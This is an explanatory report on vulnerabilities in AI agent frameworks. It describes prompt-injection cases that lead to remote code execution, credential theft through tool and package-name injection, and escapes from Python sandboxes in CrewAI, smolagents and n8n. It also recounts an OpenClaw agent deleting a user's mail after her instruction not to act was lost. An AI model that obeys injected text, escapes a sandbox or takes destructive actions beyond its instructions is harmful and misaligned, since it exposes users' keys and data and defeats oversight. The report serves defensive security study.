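# Security failures in open-source agent frameworks that run model-generated code and hold credentials

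## How an agent framework runs code and holds keys

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, code execution and online accounts. A language model by itself only produces text. The framework extracts the command or code from that text, runs it on a computer and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. The framework also holds credentials, which are secrets that grant access, such as API keys (strings that identify a customer to an online service), tokens, passwords and private keys. The agent needs them to read a mailbox or change code in a repository.

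Many widely used frameworks are open source, so anyone can install them and study their faults. These programs take in web pages, emails and bug reports from strangers and issue commands, with the keys stored nearby. A mistake in the code that handles input and issues commands can let a stranger's text or network request start a program that reads the keys.

Suppose a programmer runs an agent on a laptop. The agent has a shell tool, which lets the model run any command the programmer could type in a terminal. It also has four secrets: an API key for the model provider, a token with write access to the programmer's GitHub repositories, a cloud key and a mailbox token. The first two are in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. The other two are in files in the home directory. A thief could use the model key to run models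 at the programmer's expense, and the GitHub token to change code that other people install. The cloud key gives access to servers and stored data. The mailbox token may be the worst to lose, since password-reset links for other accounts arrive by email.

### The agent loop

LangChain, the company behind a popular library of the same name, defines an agent as "a model calling tools in a loop until a given task is complete". A programmer might ask an agent to read the newest issue (a bug report) in a public repository and suggest a fix. Almost anyone can write an issue there.

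1. The goal arrives. The framework's process is already running, with two of the secrets in its environment and the other two in files it can open. In OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install on their own computers, a long-running service called the gateway receives the request. According to OpenClaw's *Environment variables*, the gateway starts with whatever values it inherits from the shell or service that launched it, then adds more from other sources without overriding any value already present.

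2. The framework builds a prompt. It puts together standing instructions, background files, the earlier conversation and the new request. It may also add skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts that teach the agent a task. Some skills need keys of their own. As OpenClaw's *Skills* sets out, the program copies those keys into the gateway's process environment when a run starts and restores the old environment when the run ends. A run can last up to 48 hours under the default limit. The prompt itself should contain no key at all.

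3. The framework sends the prompt to the model. The model API key travels with the request so that the provider knows whom to bill, and the model does not receive it as text. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names the shell tool and supplies a command that downloads the issue. Some frameworks have the model write program code instead and pass that code to an interpreter.

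4. The framework runs the command. The operating system starts a new process under the programmer's account and, unless someone has written the framework to prevent it, gives that process a copy of the framework's environment. The command needs the GitHub token. It also gets the model API key, and it can open the two files that hold the cloud key and the mailbox token.

5. The output returns to the model. In LangChain's implementation, the tool results join the list of messages, the framework calls the model again with the longer list, and this repeats until a reply contains no tool call. The stranger's issue now stands in the same prompt as the programmer's request. If the command happened to print a secret, that secret is in the prompt too. It goes to the model provider with the next request, and it stays behind in any transcript the framework saves.

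The order of stages in the agent loop hardly varies between products. Nous Research documents a typical sequence for its Hermes agent: append the user's message, load the system prompt, call the model, execute any tool calls, append the results, and repeat. Products differ more in what they let someone insert between the stages. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, for example, describes a hook that lets a plugin inspect a tool call and block it before it runs. It also describes a cleaning step that handles the size of tool results and any image data in them, but neither feature separates a stranger's instructions from the user's.

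### Who decides what the agent may touch

LangChain is a library, so the developer who builds an application with it chooses what privileges the finished program holds, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. LangChain's security policy therefore advises developers to give the application only the permissions it needs, prefer read-only credentials, and consider running it in a container (a package that separates a program from the rest of the machine). The library can't control whether developers follow this advice.

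In a visual builder such as the open-source Langflow, a user arranges boxes for models, documents and tools on a web page and joins them with lines, and a server runs the resulting flow. The operator who set up the server chose its account, keys and network access, but the user chooses the code that uses them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) describes a 2025 test of a proprietary builder with this division. Users could write their own tools in Python, and the platform ran them without restriction, on the assumption that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. From inside the container, the testers found root certificates, the addresses of internal services and data left over from earlier sessions. The operator had never decided to give users access to any of it.

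Personal agents such as OpenClaw come with the planning loop, the tools and the connections to the host computer already included. Zhang and colleagues note that the program runs with the full privileges of the user who launches it. The user can in principle decide what the agent may do, but in practice the maintainers make most of that decision when they choose the defaults.

Coding agents, such as the open-source OpenHands, read a software project's files, edit them and run its tests. The developer who starts the agent picks the repository and supplies the tokens. Many coding agents then ask for approval before each action. In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison found that Anthropic's proprietary Claude Code required him to approve every new action when he controlled it from another device (*11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, 2026).

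### OpenClaw

A large share of the documented failures concern OpenClaw. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages. Willison traced its later names through the project's version history: CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and OpenClaw on 30 January. Reports from those weeks use whichever name was current, so Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw all refer to the same program.

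OpenClaw's repository grew from 247,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) on 2 March 2026 to about 388,000 by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August. By then "claw" had become a general word for agents that run on personal hardware, take instructions through messaging apps and carry out tasks on a schedule.

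On Willison's own OpenClaw installation, the model could read, write and edit files, run shell commands, manage the resulting processes, search and fetch web pages, and operate a browser. OpenClaw's sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code inside it can read, change or contact, is off by default, so tools run directly on the host computer. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, shell commands on the host also run without an approval prompt by default. The maintainers describe this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator and do not count it as a vulnerability. They also have a practical reason for loose defaults, recalling in GitHub's interview that users complained about tighter workspace restrictions.

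Telling an agent in its prompt not to do something is no substitute for denying it permission. Summer Yue, a user whom Willison quotes, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to take no action until she told it to. Her inbox was so large that the program had to compact the conversation by replacing older parts with a summary, which omitted her instruction. The agent then began deleting mail. Messages from her phone did not stop it, so she had to run to her computer. No attacker was involved. The agent had permission to delete mail the whole time, and only her instruction had kept it from doing so.

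### The security terms

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because step 5 of the loop puts the user's words and a stranger's words in the same prompt. Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry when he announced the project's final name on the OpenClaw site.

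Remote code execution (RCE) is an outsider's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. In an agent framework, prompt injection can lead directly to it. Eykholt and colleagues showed this on a second proprietary product, an assistant that resolves GitHub issues and whose file tools resemble those of OpenHands. They hid instructions inside an empty link in an issue, so a person viewing the page saw blank space while the assistant read the raw text. Once a repository owner had tagged the issue for the assistant, it carried out the instructions, and the testers obtained a working shell on the hosting platform. The only privilege an attacker would have needed was permission to open an issue. The development team told the testers that an owner who tags an issue consents to every action the agent then takes. That position is hard to defend when the owner cannot see what the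 issue contains.

A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted source reaches a more privileged operation. Zhang and colleagues find three main ones in OpenClaw: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts outside services. At each boundary, they ask what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. At the second boundary on the example laptop, the data is the command in the model's tool call, the privileged operation is running that command in the shell, and the component between them is whatever code checks the command first. In OpenClaw's documentation, the maintainers instead use "trust boundary" to mean one person or one group of people who trust each other, and they support only one per gateway. Everyone who can message an agent with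 tools shares its authority over those tools.

Code has ambient authority when it inherits every permission of the process that runs it, without having to request each one. In step 4 of the loop, for example, the command that downloads the issue never requests the cloud key but could read it. The hosting platform in the IBM test had the same weakness, because the container the testers got into could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

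When a project repairs a fault, it usually publishes an advisory that describes the problem and names the affected and repaired versions. Many advisories include a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier for the fault. Many also include a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score from 0 to 10. The score is higher if an attacker can exploit the fault over the network, needs no account, or needs no action from the victim. It also rises with the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. The published number is normally a base score, which does not account for what a particular installation holds, so it is the same whether a laptop holds four keys or none.

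The identifiers also don't cover every way of losing a key. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection alone, where the attacker bypassed no policy, login check or sandbox. This is a sensible rule for sorting reports, because such reports identify no particular line of code to repair, and the maintainers already advise users to assume that outsiders can manipulate the model. But a count of advisories therefore leaves out attacks that took keys from the machine while the framework worked exactly as designed.

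### Why an ordinary fault does more harm

Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published advisories on OpenClaw's source code and drew up a five-part taxonomy of faults. They describe most of the faults as ordinary software errors, such as text that reaches a shell unchecked, a file path that leads out of its folder, or a permission check that comes after the action it should have stopped. They attribute the greater harm to the authority the code runs with. In a photo gallery that runs under its own restricted account, a missing check on a file path may expose other people's photos. On the example laptop, the same missing check lets a tool call open the file with the cloud key.

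An agent framework can be insecure even when its parts are sound, if the code that joins them is faulty. Zhang and colleagues give three examples. A model may refuse a dangerous request, but the refusal has no effect if the parser (the code that reads the model's reply) strips it out. A skill may be harmless as reviewed, but its loader may run a setup script before the permission check. A sandbox may confine the shell while another component resolves a path outside the sandbox.

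The risk comes from acting on untrusted text as well as from having broad authority. A text editor on the same laptop also runs with all the programmer's permissions, but few people worry about it because it rarely acts on text from strangers. A web browser does so constantly, which is why browser makers have spent years moving the code that handles web pages into separate processes with very few privileges. A personal agent also acts on untrusted text, and it has the same broad permissions as the editor. According to Zhang and colleagues, it lacks the browser's internal separation, so every stage between input and action runs with the same privileges on the host. Turning on OpenClaw's sandbox moves tool execution into an isolated environment, but the gateway stays on the host, where a fault in its code can still expose the user's files and keys.

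## How outside text becomes running code

In step 4 of the agent loop, the framework runs what the model supplied. Some frameworks are designed to have the model write a whole program, which they pass to an interpreter. In others the model supplies only a value, such as a file name, package name or search term, which the framework inserts into a command or expression that a programmer wrote in advance.

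Maintainers of a framework designed to run the model's programs can't remove that ability, so they have to limit what the programs can reach. If a framework needs only a package name, its maintainers can have it treat the input as a name and never run any of it as code.

### Programs that the model writes

*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for companies and public authorities, describes a website that solves mathematical problems. A visitor types a problem in ordinary language, a model writes code to solve it, and the website runs that code on its server. A hostile visitor can word the "problem" so that the model writes code to encrypt the connected database or return its contents. The visitor can therefore run code of their choice on the server while every part of the website works as its developer intended.

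Early versions of LangChain included a ready-made component called LLMMathChain, which asked the model to turn a question into a Python expression. It then ran the reply with exec, a built-in Python function that runs any text it receives as a program. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the company's advisory database, a prompt injection could run arbitrary code this way in every version through 0.0.131. The security company Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374* gives the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

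Code run with exec has more direct access to the keys than the shell command in the earlier laptop example. That command received a copy of the environment variables, and a careful programmer could have removed the keys from the copy. The exec function runs the model's code inside the framework's own process, where it can read the original variables and everything else the process holds in memory.

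The vulnerability database Safety lists LangChain 0.0.142 as the release with the fix. LLMMathChain now evaluates expressions with numexpr, a library for numerical formulas, instead of exec. This fix was practical because arithmetic needs only numbers, operators and a few functions.

PALChain, another LangChain component, was harder to repair because it had the model solve word problems by writing short Python programs, which a calculator could not replace. Wiz's *CVE-2023-36258* traces the fault, which also scored 9.8, to a function that sent the question to the model and passed the reply to exec without validating it.

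LangChain responded by moving PALChain into a separate package, langchain-experimental. According to the Safety database, version 0.0.247 of the main package no longer contained PALChain. GitLab's database lists 0.0.247 as the first safe version, while Wiz's lists 0.0.236. After the move, installing LangChain no longer installed PALChain, but anyone who installed langchain-experimental still got a component that ran code written by the model.

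The maintainers then tried to check the code before running it. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes how an attacker could bypass this check because it did not block Python's import statement, which loads other libraries. Safety lists two more CVE numbers from 2024 for later fixes that were also incomplete.

LangChain also added an opt-in flag, allow_dangerous_code, which developers must set to true before its data-analysis agents will run generated code. The flag, which visitors to the finished application never see, makes it hard for developers to enable code execution by accident but does not confine the code afterwards. Developers must do that themselves, much as the visual builder in the IBM test left safeguards to its users.

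Other projects used the same design. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported that prompt injection led to code execution in Vanna.AI, a library that answers plain-language questions about a database. The researcher Tong Liu found the same fault independently, so it has two CVE numbers and appears twice in CVE counts.

In 2026 the fault appeared in PraisonAI, an open-source agent framework, as CVE-2026-61447, which affects versions before 1.6.78. The framework's CodeAgent component ran Python from the model without examining the code's structure, restricting imports or using a sandbox. According to the security company Rapid7, an attacker who influenced the model's output could take every secret in the environment and run code on the host. By 2026, LangChain's advisories on the same design had been public for about three years.

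### Tracing the path from prompt to exec

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, looked for this fault systematically. They built a tool, LLMSmith, that searches a framework's source code backwards from the point of danger:

1. It starts with a function that can run code, such as exec, eval (which evaluates text as a Python expression) or subprocess.run (which starts another program).
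2. It searches the source files for that function's name, and maps which functions call which others in the files that contain it.
3. It picks out the callers and repeats the search for each of them.
4. It stops when it reaches a function that application developers call directly, or when it finds no more callers.

In LangChain, for example, the search led from exec to a Python tool, then to the component that runs agents, and then to create_pandas_dataframe_agent, which sets up an agent to answer questions about a table of data. A developer who called that function might not have known that it could lead to exec.

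LLMSmith reduced the amount of code it had to analyze by searching backwards. PyCG, an existing tool that maps all the calls in a project, produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after more than 24 hours. Across 11 frameworks, LLMSmith extracted 51 chains of calls and PyCG extracted 13.

Liu and colleagues checked each of the 51 call chains by hand, because a chain can connect two functions without letting an outsider's text pass from one to the other. They found that 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. In some of the others, the tool had mixed up two functions with the same name, or no outsider could control the value that reached exec. Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, ran its Python code in separate containers.

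*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* reports 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution (RCE) and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. For 11 of the 20, the researchers' description of the cause begins with "Execute code without checking". The abstract places the 20 in 11 frameworks, but the breakdown lists none for Auto-GPT, which leaves ten. The researchers received 13 new CVE numbers. Smaller totals also circulate because the paper's first version, from September 2023, covered only six frameworks and reported 13 vulnerabilities.

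They then tested 51 public web applications. They found 24 of these by searching GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions, and had the source code for them. They picked the other 27 from app directories and social media, mostly by keywords such as "data analysis" and "csv".

Live applications are hard to test because a model can make up the output of code it never ran. One application returned plausible output from a file it had no way to open. So the researchers first asked each application for three results that a model is unlikely to guess, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string, and continued only if at least two were correct. Twenty applications passed. The researchers achieved remote code execution (RCE) in 16 of them and could inject commands into a database in a seventeenth. They could open a remote shell on the server in 14, and could become its administrator in four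 of those.

The attacks succeeded against a third of the applications, but this does not estimate the rate for web applications in general, because the researchers chose ones that seemed likely to run generated code. Only two of the other 34 had a known protection against generated code, which was to run it in the visitor's browser instead of on the server. Of the rest, thirteen were malfunctioning, ten could not run code, and three restricted what a visitor could type. The researchers could not identify why the attacks failed against the remaining six.

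Seven of the 16 applications with RCE ran a command when the researchers simply asked for it. In another seven, the researchers had to word the request to overcome the application's standing instructions or the model's refusals, and in two they had to get around limits on the code itself. PandasAI, a data-analysis library, had some accidental protection because it wrapped each question in a long template about the table and the expected output, and a short malicious request often lost its effect among all that text. Liu and colleagues got past the template by rewording the request.

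The study also shows how one visitor can use a prompt to steal another visitor's key. Most of the applications kept the owner's OpenAI key in an environment variable that any code running on the server could read. Many also asked visitors to enter their own keys. On a local copy of one real application, the researchers used their access to alter its main file so that it recorded each key a visitor entered and sent it to the researchers. The application otherwise behaved normally.

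### Values pasted into a command

Programmers often write a command with a gap in it, such as "install the package ___", which the program fills in before sending the command to an interpreter. The interpreter receives a single string, with no record of which characters the programmer wrote and which came from elsewhere. If the inserted value contains a character that has a special meaning in the command language, the interpreter may run the rest of the value as an instruction. SQL injection is an example of this problem, in which text from a web form changes a database query.

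Microsoft (2026) found such a fault in Semantic Kernel, its own open-source framework for building agents, and demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search function with "Paris" as the city. To select the hotels in that city, the framework inserted the city's name into the text of a small Python function and passed that text to eval. It did not neutralise special characters in the name, so a crafted value could close the quotation early and continue as code.

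The developers had foreseen some of this danger and added three safeguards. Before evaluating the text, the framework checked that it was a single function expression and rejected it if it contained any name on a list of dangerous ones. It also removed Python's built-in functions from the environment in which the text ran. Microsoft's researchers got past all three. Their code was a single function expression, used several names missing from the list, and reached powerful functions through ordinary Python objects instead of the built-ins.

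The repaired version relies mainly on allowlists. It accepts only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and allows calls only to functions known to be safe. The only bare name an expression can contain is the one for the record being tested. The repaired version also keeps a blocklist of dangerous attributes as an extra layer of protection.

An agent was exposed if it used Semantic Kernel's Python package before version 1.39.4 and searched the framework's in-memory store with the default filter. The attacker also needed a way to influence what the agent read. The official record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), appeared on 19 February with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. Microsoft published its full account eleven weeks later.

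The default filter only had to compare the hotel's city with the city in the request. Python can compare two pieces of text directly, without building code from them, and the requested city would then have been treated as text, whatever characters it contained.

In Microsoft's other case, CVE-2026-25592, the sandbox itself worked. A plugin in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel ran the model's code in an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud, with its own file system, and helper functions on the host moved files in and out. A developer had mistakenly labeled the download helper as a tool the model could call. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the location.

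An attacker could exploit this with two injected instructions. The first would have the model write a script inside the sandbox, where it was harmless. The second would have the model save the script to the Windows Startup folder, so that it would run on the host with the user's permissions the next time they signed in.

Version 1.71.0 removed the label, so the model can no longer call the helper. Developers can still call it from their own code, but Microsoft added a check that the destination is in a permitted folder.

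The upload helper had the reverse fault in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could make it copy files such as SSH keys, which grant access to other machines, into the sandbox. The sandbox's isolation would not have protected those keys, because trusted code on the host would have copied them in. Microsoft added a similar path check for uploads, but developers have to turn it on.

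### A package name and AWS credentials

The Amazon Bedrock AgentCore SDK is an open-source Python library for building agents on Amazon Web Services. Its install_packages() function adds Python packages to the sandbox where an agent's code runs. The function checked each package name, put it into a command for pip (Python's package installer), and sent the command to the sandbox, which ran it in a shell. Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, found a way to hide another command in the package name.

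AWS needed two attempts to fix the fault, according to Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026). The original check blocked five characters but missed one that the shell also treats as special. In April 2026 AWS released version 1.6.1, which instead checked that the text had the form of a package name. But pip also accepts "extras", optional components listed in brackets after the name. The new rule allowed almost anything inside the brackets, and Garcia hid a command there.

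Version 1.18.1, released in July, tightened the rule and put each name in quotes so that the shell treats it as plain text. The quoting is the more important change because the original blocklist and the rule in version 1.6.1 both depended on recognising every dangerous name in advance. With correct quoting, the shell does not run a dangerous name even if the check misses it.

AWS and BeyondTrust emphasise different dangers in the original fault. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) focuses mainly on options passed to pip itself. A crafted "name" could direct pip to a package server that an attacker controls, or expose files from the sandbox. BeyondTrust concentrated on separate shell commands, and OSV's *Improper neutralization of argument delimiters in AWS Bedrock AgentCore Python SDK install_packages()* (2026) also describes arbitrary command execution. Both dangers were real, and preventing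 a value from starting a second command does not necessarily stop it from changing what the original command does.

The commands ran inside the sandbox and did not escape the virtual machine around it. The attacker could still obtain credentials, because some customers had given the sandbox an execution role, a set of AWS permissions for which the service issues temporary keys. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists BeyondTrust's three conditions for this: text that an attacker could influence had to reach install_packages(), the SDK version had to be vulnerable, and the customer had to have attached a role. The role's permissions determined how much damage the attacker could do. The attacker's activity could look like the application's normal work in AWS's logs.

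Both faults score 7.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.4 under CVSS 4.0, whether or not a customer attached a role. BeyondTrust advises customers to attach a role only if the code needs access to AWS, and to keep that role's permissions narrow.

For customers who can't upgrade, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises against passing untrusted or model-generated input to the function. This advice is hard to follow in an agent that chooses its own packages. If an application must accept package names from such input, AWS suggests strictly validating them first.

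### Why a more resistant model is not enough

Academics appear to have done little research on the path from a tool call to running code. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and classed 66% as work on attacks through the model's input, such as prompt injection. Only four papers (4.7%) dealt with faults in the actions that follow, such as code injection and sandbox escape. These shares measure researchers' attention, not the number of faults in software in use.

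Better training can reduce the chance that a model obeys a hidden instruction. An agent may read a great many documents, though, and a small chance adds up. Suppose that each hostile document succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one document fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n documents all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

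If each hostile document has a 1% chance of making the agent follow its instructions, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If training cuts the chance per document to 0.1%, the chance over 100 documents falls to about 10%, but it reaches 63% again after 1,000. These numbers are only illustrative, since the chance per document depends on the model, the attack and the agent's task.

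Real attempts are also not independent, so the formula can greatly overstate the danger. If an attacker sends the same text to the same model 100 times, the outcomes will tend to agree. In the extreme case, each text either always works or never does. If one text in a hundred works and the agent reads a single randomly chosen text 100 times, the attacker's chance of success is still 1%.

Treating p as fixed can also understate the danger. With an open-source framework, an attacker can install a copy, connect it to the same model, and try different texts in private until one works reliably. The attack may then succeed with the first document the victim's agent reads. The same text may also work against many other installations that use that model, so many losses can occur at once even if the average success rate is low.

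The formula also covers only the model's decision. An attack does harm only if the framework then runs the model's output as code. If this happens with probability q once the model has been fooled, each document has a p × q chance of getting its code to run. Training lowers p, but nobody can show that it has reached zero for every possible text. An ordinary software fix can bring q to zero for a particular fault. For example, once the shell treats a package name as plain text, no name can start a second command, although the package itself may still be malicious. In a framework that runs the model's programs by design, q stays close to one, and only limits on what those programs can access will reduce the harm.

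Some attacks work without fooling the model. BeyondTrust points out that a malicious package name could come from an untrusted repository's dependency file, which lists the packages a project needs. When a user asks the agent to set up the project, the agent passes the listed names to the installer. The model has followed the user's instruction correctly, and the file contains no conflicting instruction for it to ignore.

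In other cases the model is not involved. Three of the 20 vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues found did not need a prompt. Two were triggered when an application loaded a crafted file, and one was triggered by a network request to Langflow. Microsoft advises treating every tool parameter that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. For framework developers, that means checking each parameter's value in the code that uses it, even when the model has worked correctly.

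## Restricted interpreters inside the agent's own process

A restricted interpreter is the simplest way to limit what a model's program can reach. It is a sandbox inside the agent's own process that restricts what the programming language allows. It starts instantly and needs no container or extra service. But the model's code still shares a process with the framework's keys, as it does with exec, so only the interpreter's restrictions protect those keys.

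### Filtering the syntax tree

Before Python or JavaScript runs a program, it parses the text into a syntax tree, a structure that records how the parts of the program fit together. For example, the line "total = price * 2" becomes an assignment with a name on one side and a multiplication on the other. A framework can build the same tree before running the code and check it for anything the framework forbids. This works better than searching the text, because the tree distinguishes a call to a function named "open" from the word "open" in a comment.

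A typical restricted interpreter has three stages:

1. It parses the program and rejects it if the tree contains a forbidden import, function name or attribute.
2. It prepares a reduced set of built-in functions. Python normally gives every program functions such as open, which reads and writes files, and the framework leaves the dangerous ones out.
3. It runs the program with only the remaining functions available.

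The first stage checks names as they appear in the program, but it can't always determine which objects those names will refer to at runtime.

### Why removing a name leaves the function within reach

In Python every value is an object, including numbers, functions and modules (files of code that a program can import), and a program can follow links from one object to another. Every object links to its class, and every class links to the more general classes above it, up to a single root class. From the root, Python can list the classes below it, including many from libraries that the framework has loaded. Those classes contain functions, and a function written in Python links to the global variables of its module, which include any other modules that the module imported. Following these links eventually leads to a function that can open files or start programs.

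Let S be the set of objects a program receives at the start, and R(S) the set of everything it can reach from S by following links. Let D be the set of dangerous objects. The restricted interpreter is safe only if

R(S) ∩ D = ∅,

which means that no chain of links leads from the starting objects to a dangerous one. When a framework leaves open out of the built-in functions, it takes one object out of S. The function still exists in the process, and it stays in R(S) as long as any other chain leads to it.

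The maintainers can't delete the dangerous functions, because the framework and its libraries need them in the same process. An attacker needs only one chain, so the maintainers must block every chain. The chains also differ between installations, because Python's network of objects changes with the language version and the modules an application has loaded (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026, *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*). A filter that blocks every chain on the maintainer's computer may therefore miss one on a user's.

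### CrewAI

CrewAI is an open-source Python framework for building groups of agents that work on a task together. Its Code Interpreter tool was meant to run the model's Python in a Docker container. Developers enabled it by setting allow_code_execution to true or by adding the tool to an agent themselves. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found four flaws in the framework. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, describes them in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026).

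Each time the tool ran code, it checked whether Docker was available. If not, it ran the code in a restricted interpreter called SandboxPython. Docker can be unavailable for ordinary reasons, such as a crash or a missing installation. The agent would keep answering as usual, so the developer might not notice that the code was not running in a container.

SandboxPython's list of forbidden modules omitted ctypes, which comes with Python and lets a program call functions in libraries written in C, including the ones Python itself uses to open files and start other programs. Limits on Python's built-in functions don't affect these C functions, so code could escape by importing ctypes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives this flaw a CVSS score of 9.6.

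A second identifier, CVE-2026-2287, covers the switch itself. CrewAI did not properly check that Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checked before every execution and that its documentation described the fallback, but acknowledged that users might expect Docker isolation throughout. The documentation offered little protection to users whose Docker service stopped after they had read it.

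The other two flaws were in tools that fetch information for the agent. The JSON loader, which reads data files, accepted any path on the server (CVE-2026-2285). The search tools accepted any web address (CVE-2026-2286). This allowed server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes a server send requests to addresses the outsider can't reach directly. On a cloud server, one such address may belong to the metadata service, which can issue temporary keys to programs on the machine.

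An attacker could start the chain with a prompt injection in something the agent read. If Docker was unavailable, the injected instructions could make the model write code that escaped through ctypes and ran on the host. CERT/CC also warns of a sandbox bypass and file access on machines using Docker, and of full remote code execution where the tool was in "unsafe" mode. An attacker could use the file and web-address flaws to steal credentials without running code on the host.

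CERT/CC notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026 and published its note on 30 March, when no complete patch existed. CrewAI planned to add ctypes and related modules to the forbidden list, which would have blocked the reported route but left the other links between Python's objects in place. It was also considering a "fail closed" option, which would refuse to run code when Docker is unavailable.

By 20 May the maintainers had removed the entire Code Interpreter tool, including its Docker sandbox. They deprecated the allow_code_execution setting and now refer developers to separate sandbox services such as E2B and Daytona. For the other two flaws, they added shared checks on file paths and web addresses, which more than 20 tools now use. The checks block requests to private, internal and cloud-metadata addresses, but CrewAI kept an environment variable that allows unsafe paths.

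### smolagents

CrewAI's fallback listed what to forbid, while Hugging Face's smolagents library took the stricter approach of listing what to allow. Its agents write their actions as Python programs, which by default run on the user's machine in a component called LocalPythonExecutor.

Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, part of the documentation for version 1.13, explains that the executor goes through the program's syntax tree and carries out one operation at a time, instead of handing the program to the normal Python interpreter. It stops with an error at any operation not defined in the executor. A program can import only modules on a short list, such as math and datetime, unless the developer adds others. A limit on the number of operations stops endless loops.

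The developers also knew that an allowed module could lead to a forbidden one. Python's random module, for example, contains a link to os, which can run system commands, and the executor blocked that link. Hugging Face reported that it had used the executor for various tasks without seeing any damage, but warned that no local Python sandbox could be completely secure. It advised anyone who wanted to run generated code securely to isolate it from their own machine.

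The warning soon proved correct. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, a July 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attackers could use the allowed modules and functions to escape the executor in version 1.14.0 and run any code on the host. The allowlist had limited the objects a program started with, but the program could still reach dangerous objects through some of them. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0.

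OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) lists a score of 7.6 for this flaw, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), the record from the Python advisory database, lists 9.9. Both scores use the same ratings for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. They differ on whether the victim must act first and whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. The second point depends on whether the executor counts as a security boundary.

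Two more escapes followed. In September 2025, JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) described how attackers could escape through the special attributes that link Python objects to their classes, because the executor did not check all of them. Version 1.21.0 contained a fix, but in March 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) reported that it was incomplete. INCIBE's entry rates the remaining flaw 6.3 under CVSS 3 but only 2.1 under CVSS 4.

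Hugging Face also added a check on every value that an operation returns. The check allows ordinary types, such as numbers and lists, but blocks dangerous functions and modules. Checking values is better than checking names, because a dangerous function can be given another name. But the check has to recognise every dangerous object, and Hugging Face said in the same announcement that local execution is never completely safe.

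Developers can also weaken the executor by adding modules to its import list. The security company NCC Group recommends against this. If an agent needs a database or the internet, the company suggests writing a specific tool with its own limits and leaving the generated Python to do arithmetic, handle text and call tools.

The introduction to Roucher's *smolagents 1.25.0* (2026), released on 14 May, warned that the local executor "must not be used as a security boundary", but the technical reference for the same version, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, described it as "suitable for running untrusted code". A developer who read only the reference would have had good reason to rely on the executor. Hugging Face replaced that description in the reference for version 1.26.0 with "It is not a security sandbox" and told developers to use a remote executor for untrusted code.

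### n8n

n8n is a platform for automating tasks, on which users connect services, AI models and short pieces of code into workflows. It is source-available rather than open source. Anyone can read the code, but its "fair-code" licence restricts commercial use, although, as Techzine notes, people often consider it open source.

n8n's Python sandbox was stricter about imports than the smolagents executor. It forbade all imports by default and also removed 22 built-in functions. The security researcher Nehorai (2026) still found a way out, described in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-0863, has a severity score of 8.5.

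The escape combined string formatting with exception handling. Python's formatting feature can follow links named inside a piece of text, which a syntax-tree filter treats as a harmless string. Formatting by itself returns only a description of an object, not the object. But in version 3.10, Python's developers added a link from one kind of error to the object involved, to help programmers find bugs. Attackers could use that link to reach the object itself. A filter that was correct for Python 3.9 could therefore fail after an upgrade, without any change to the filter.

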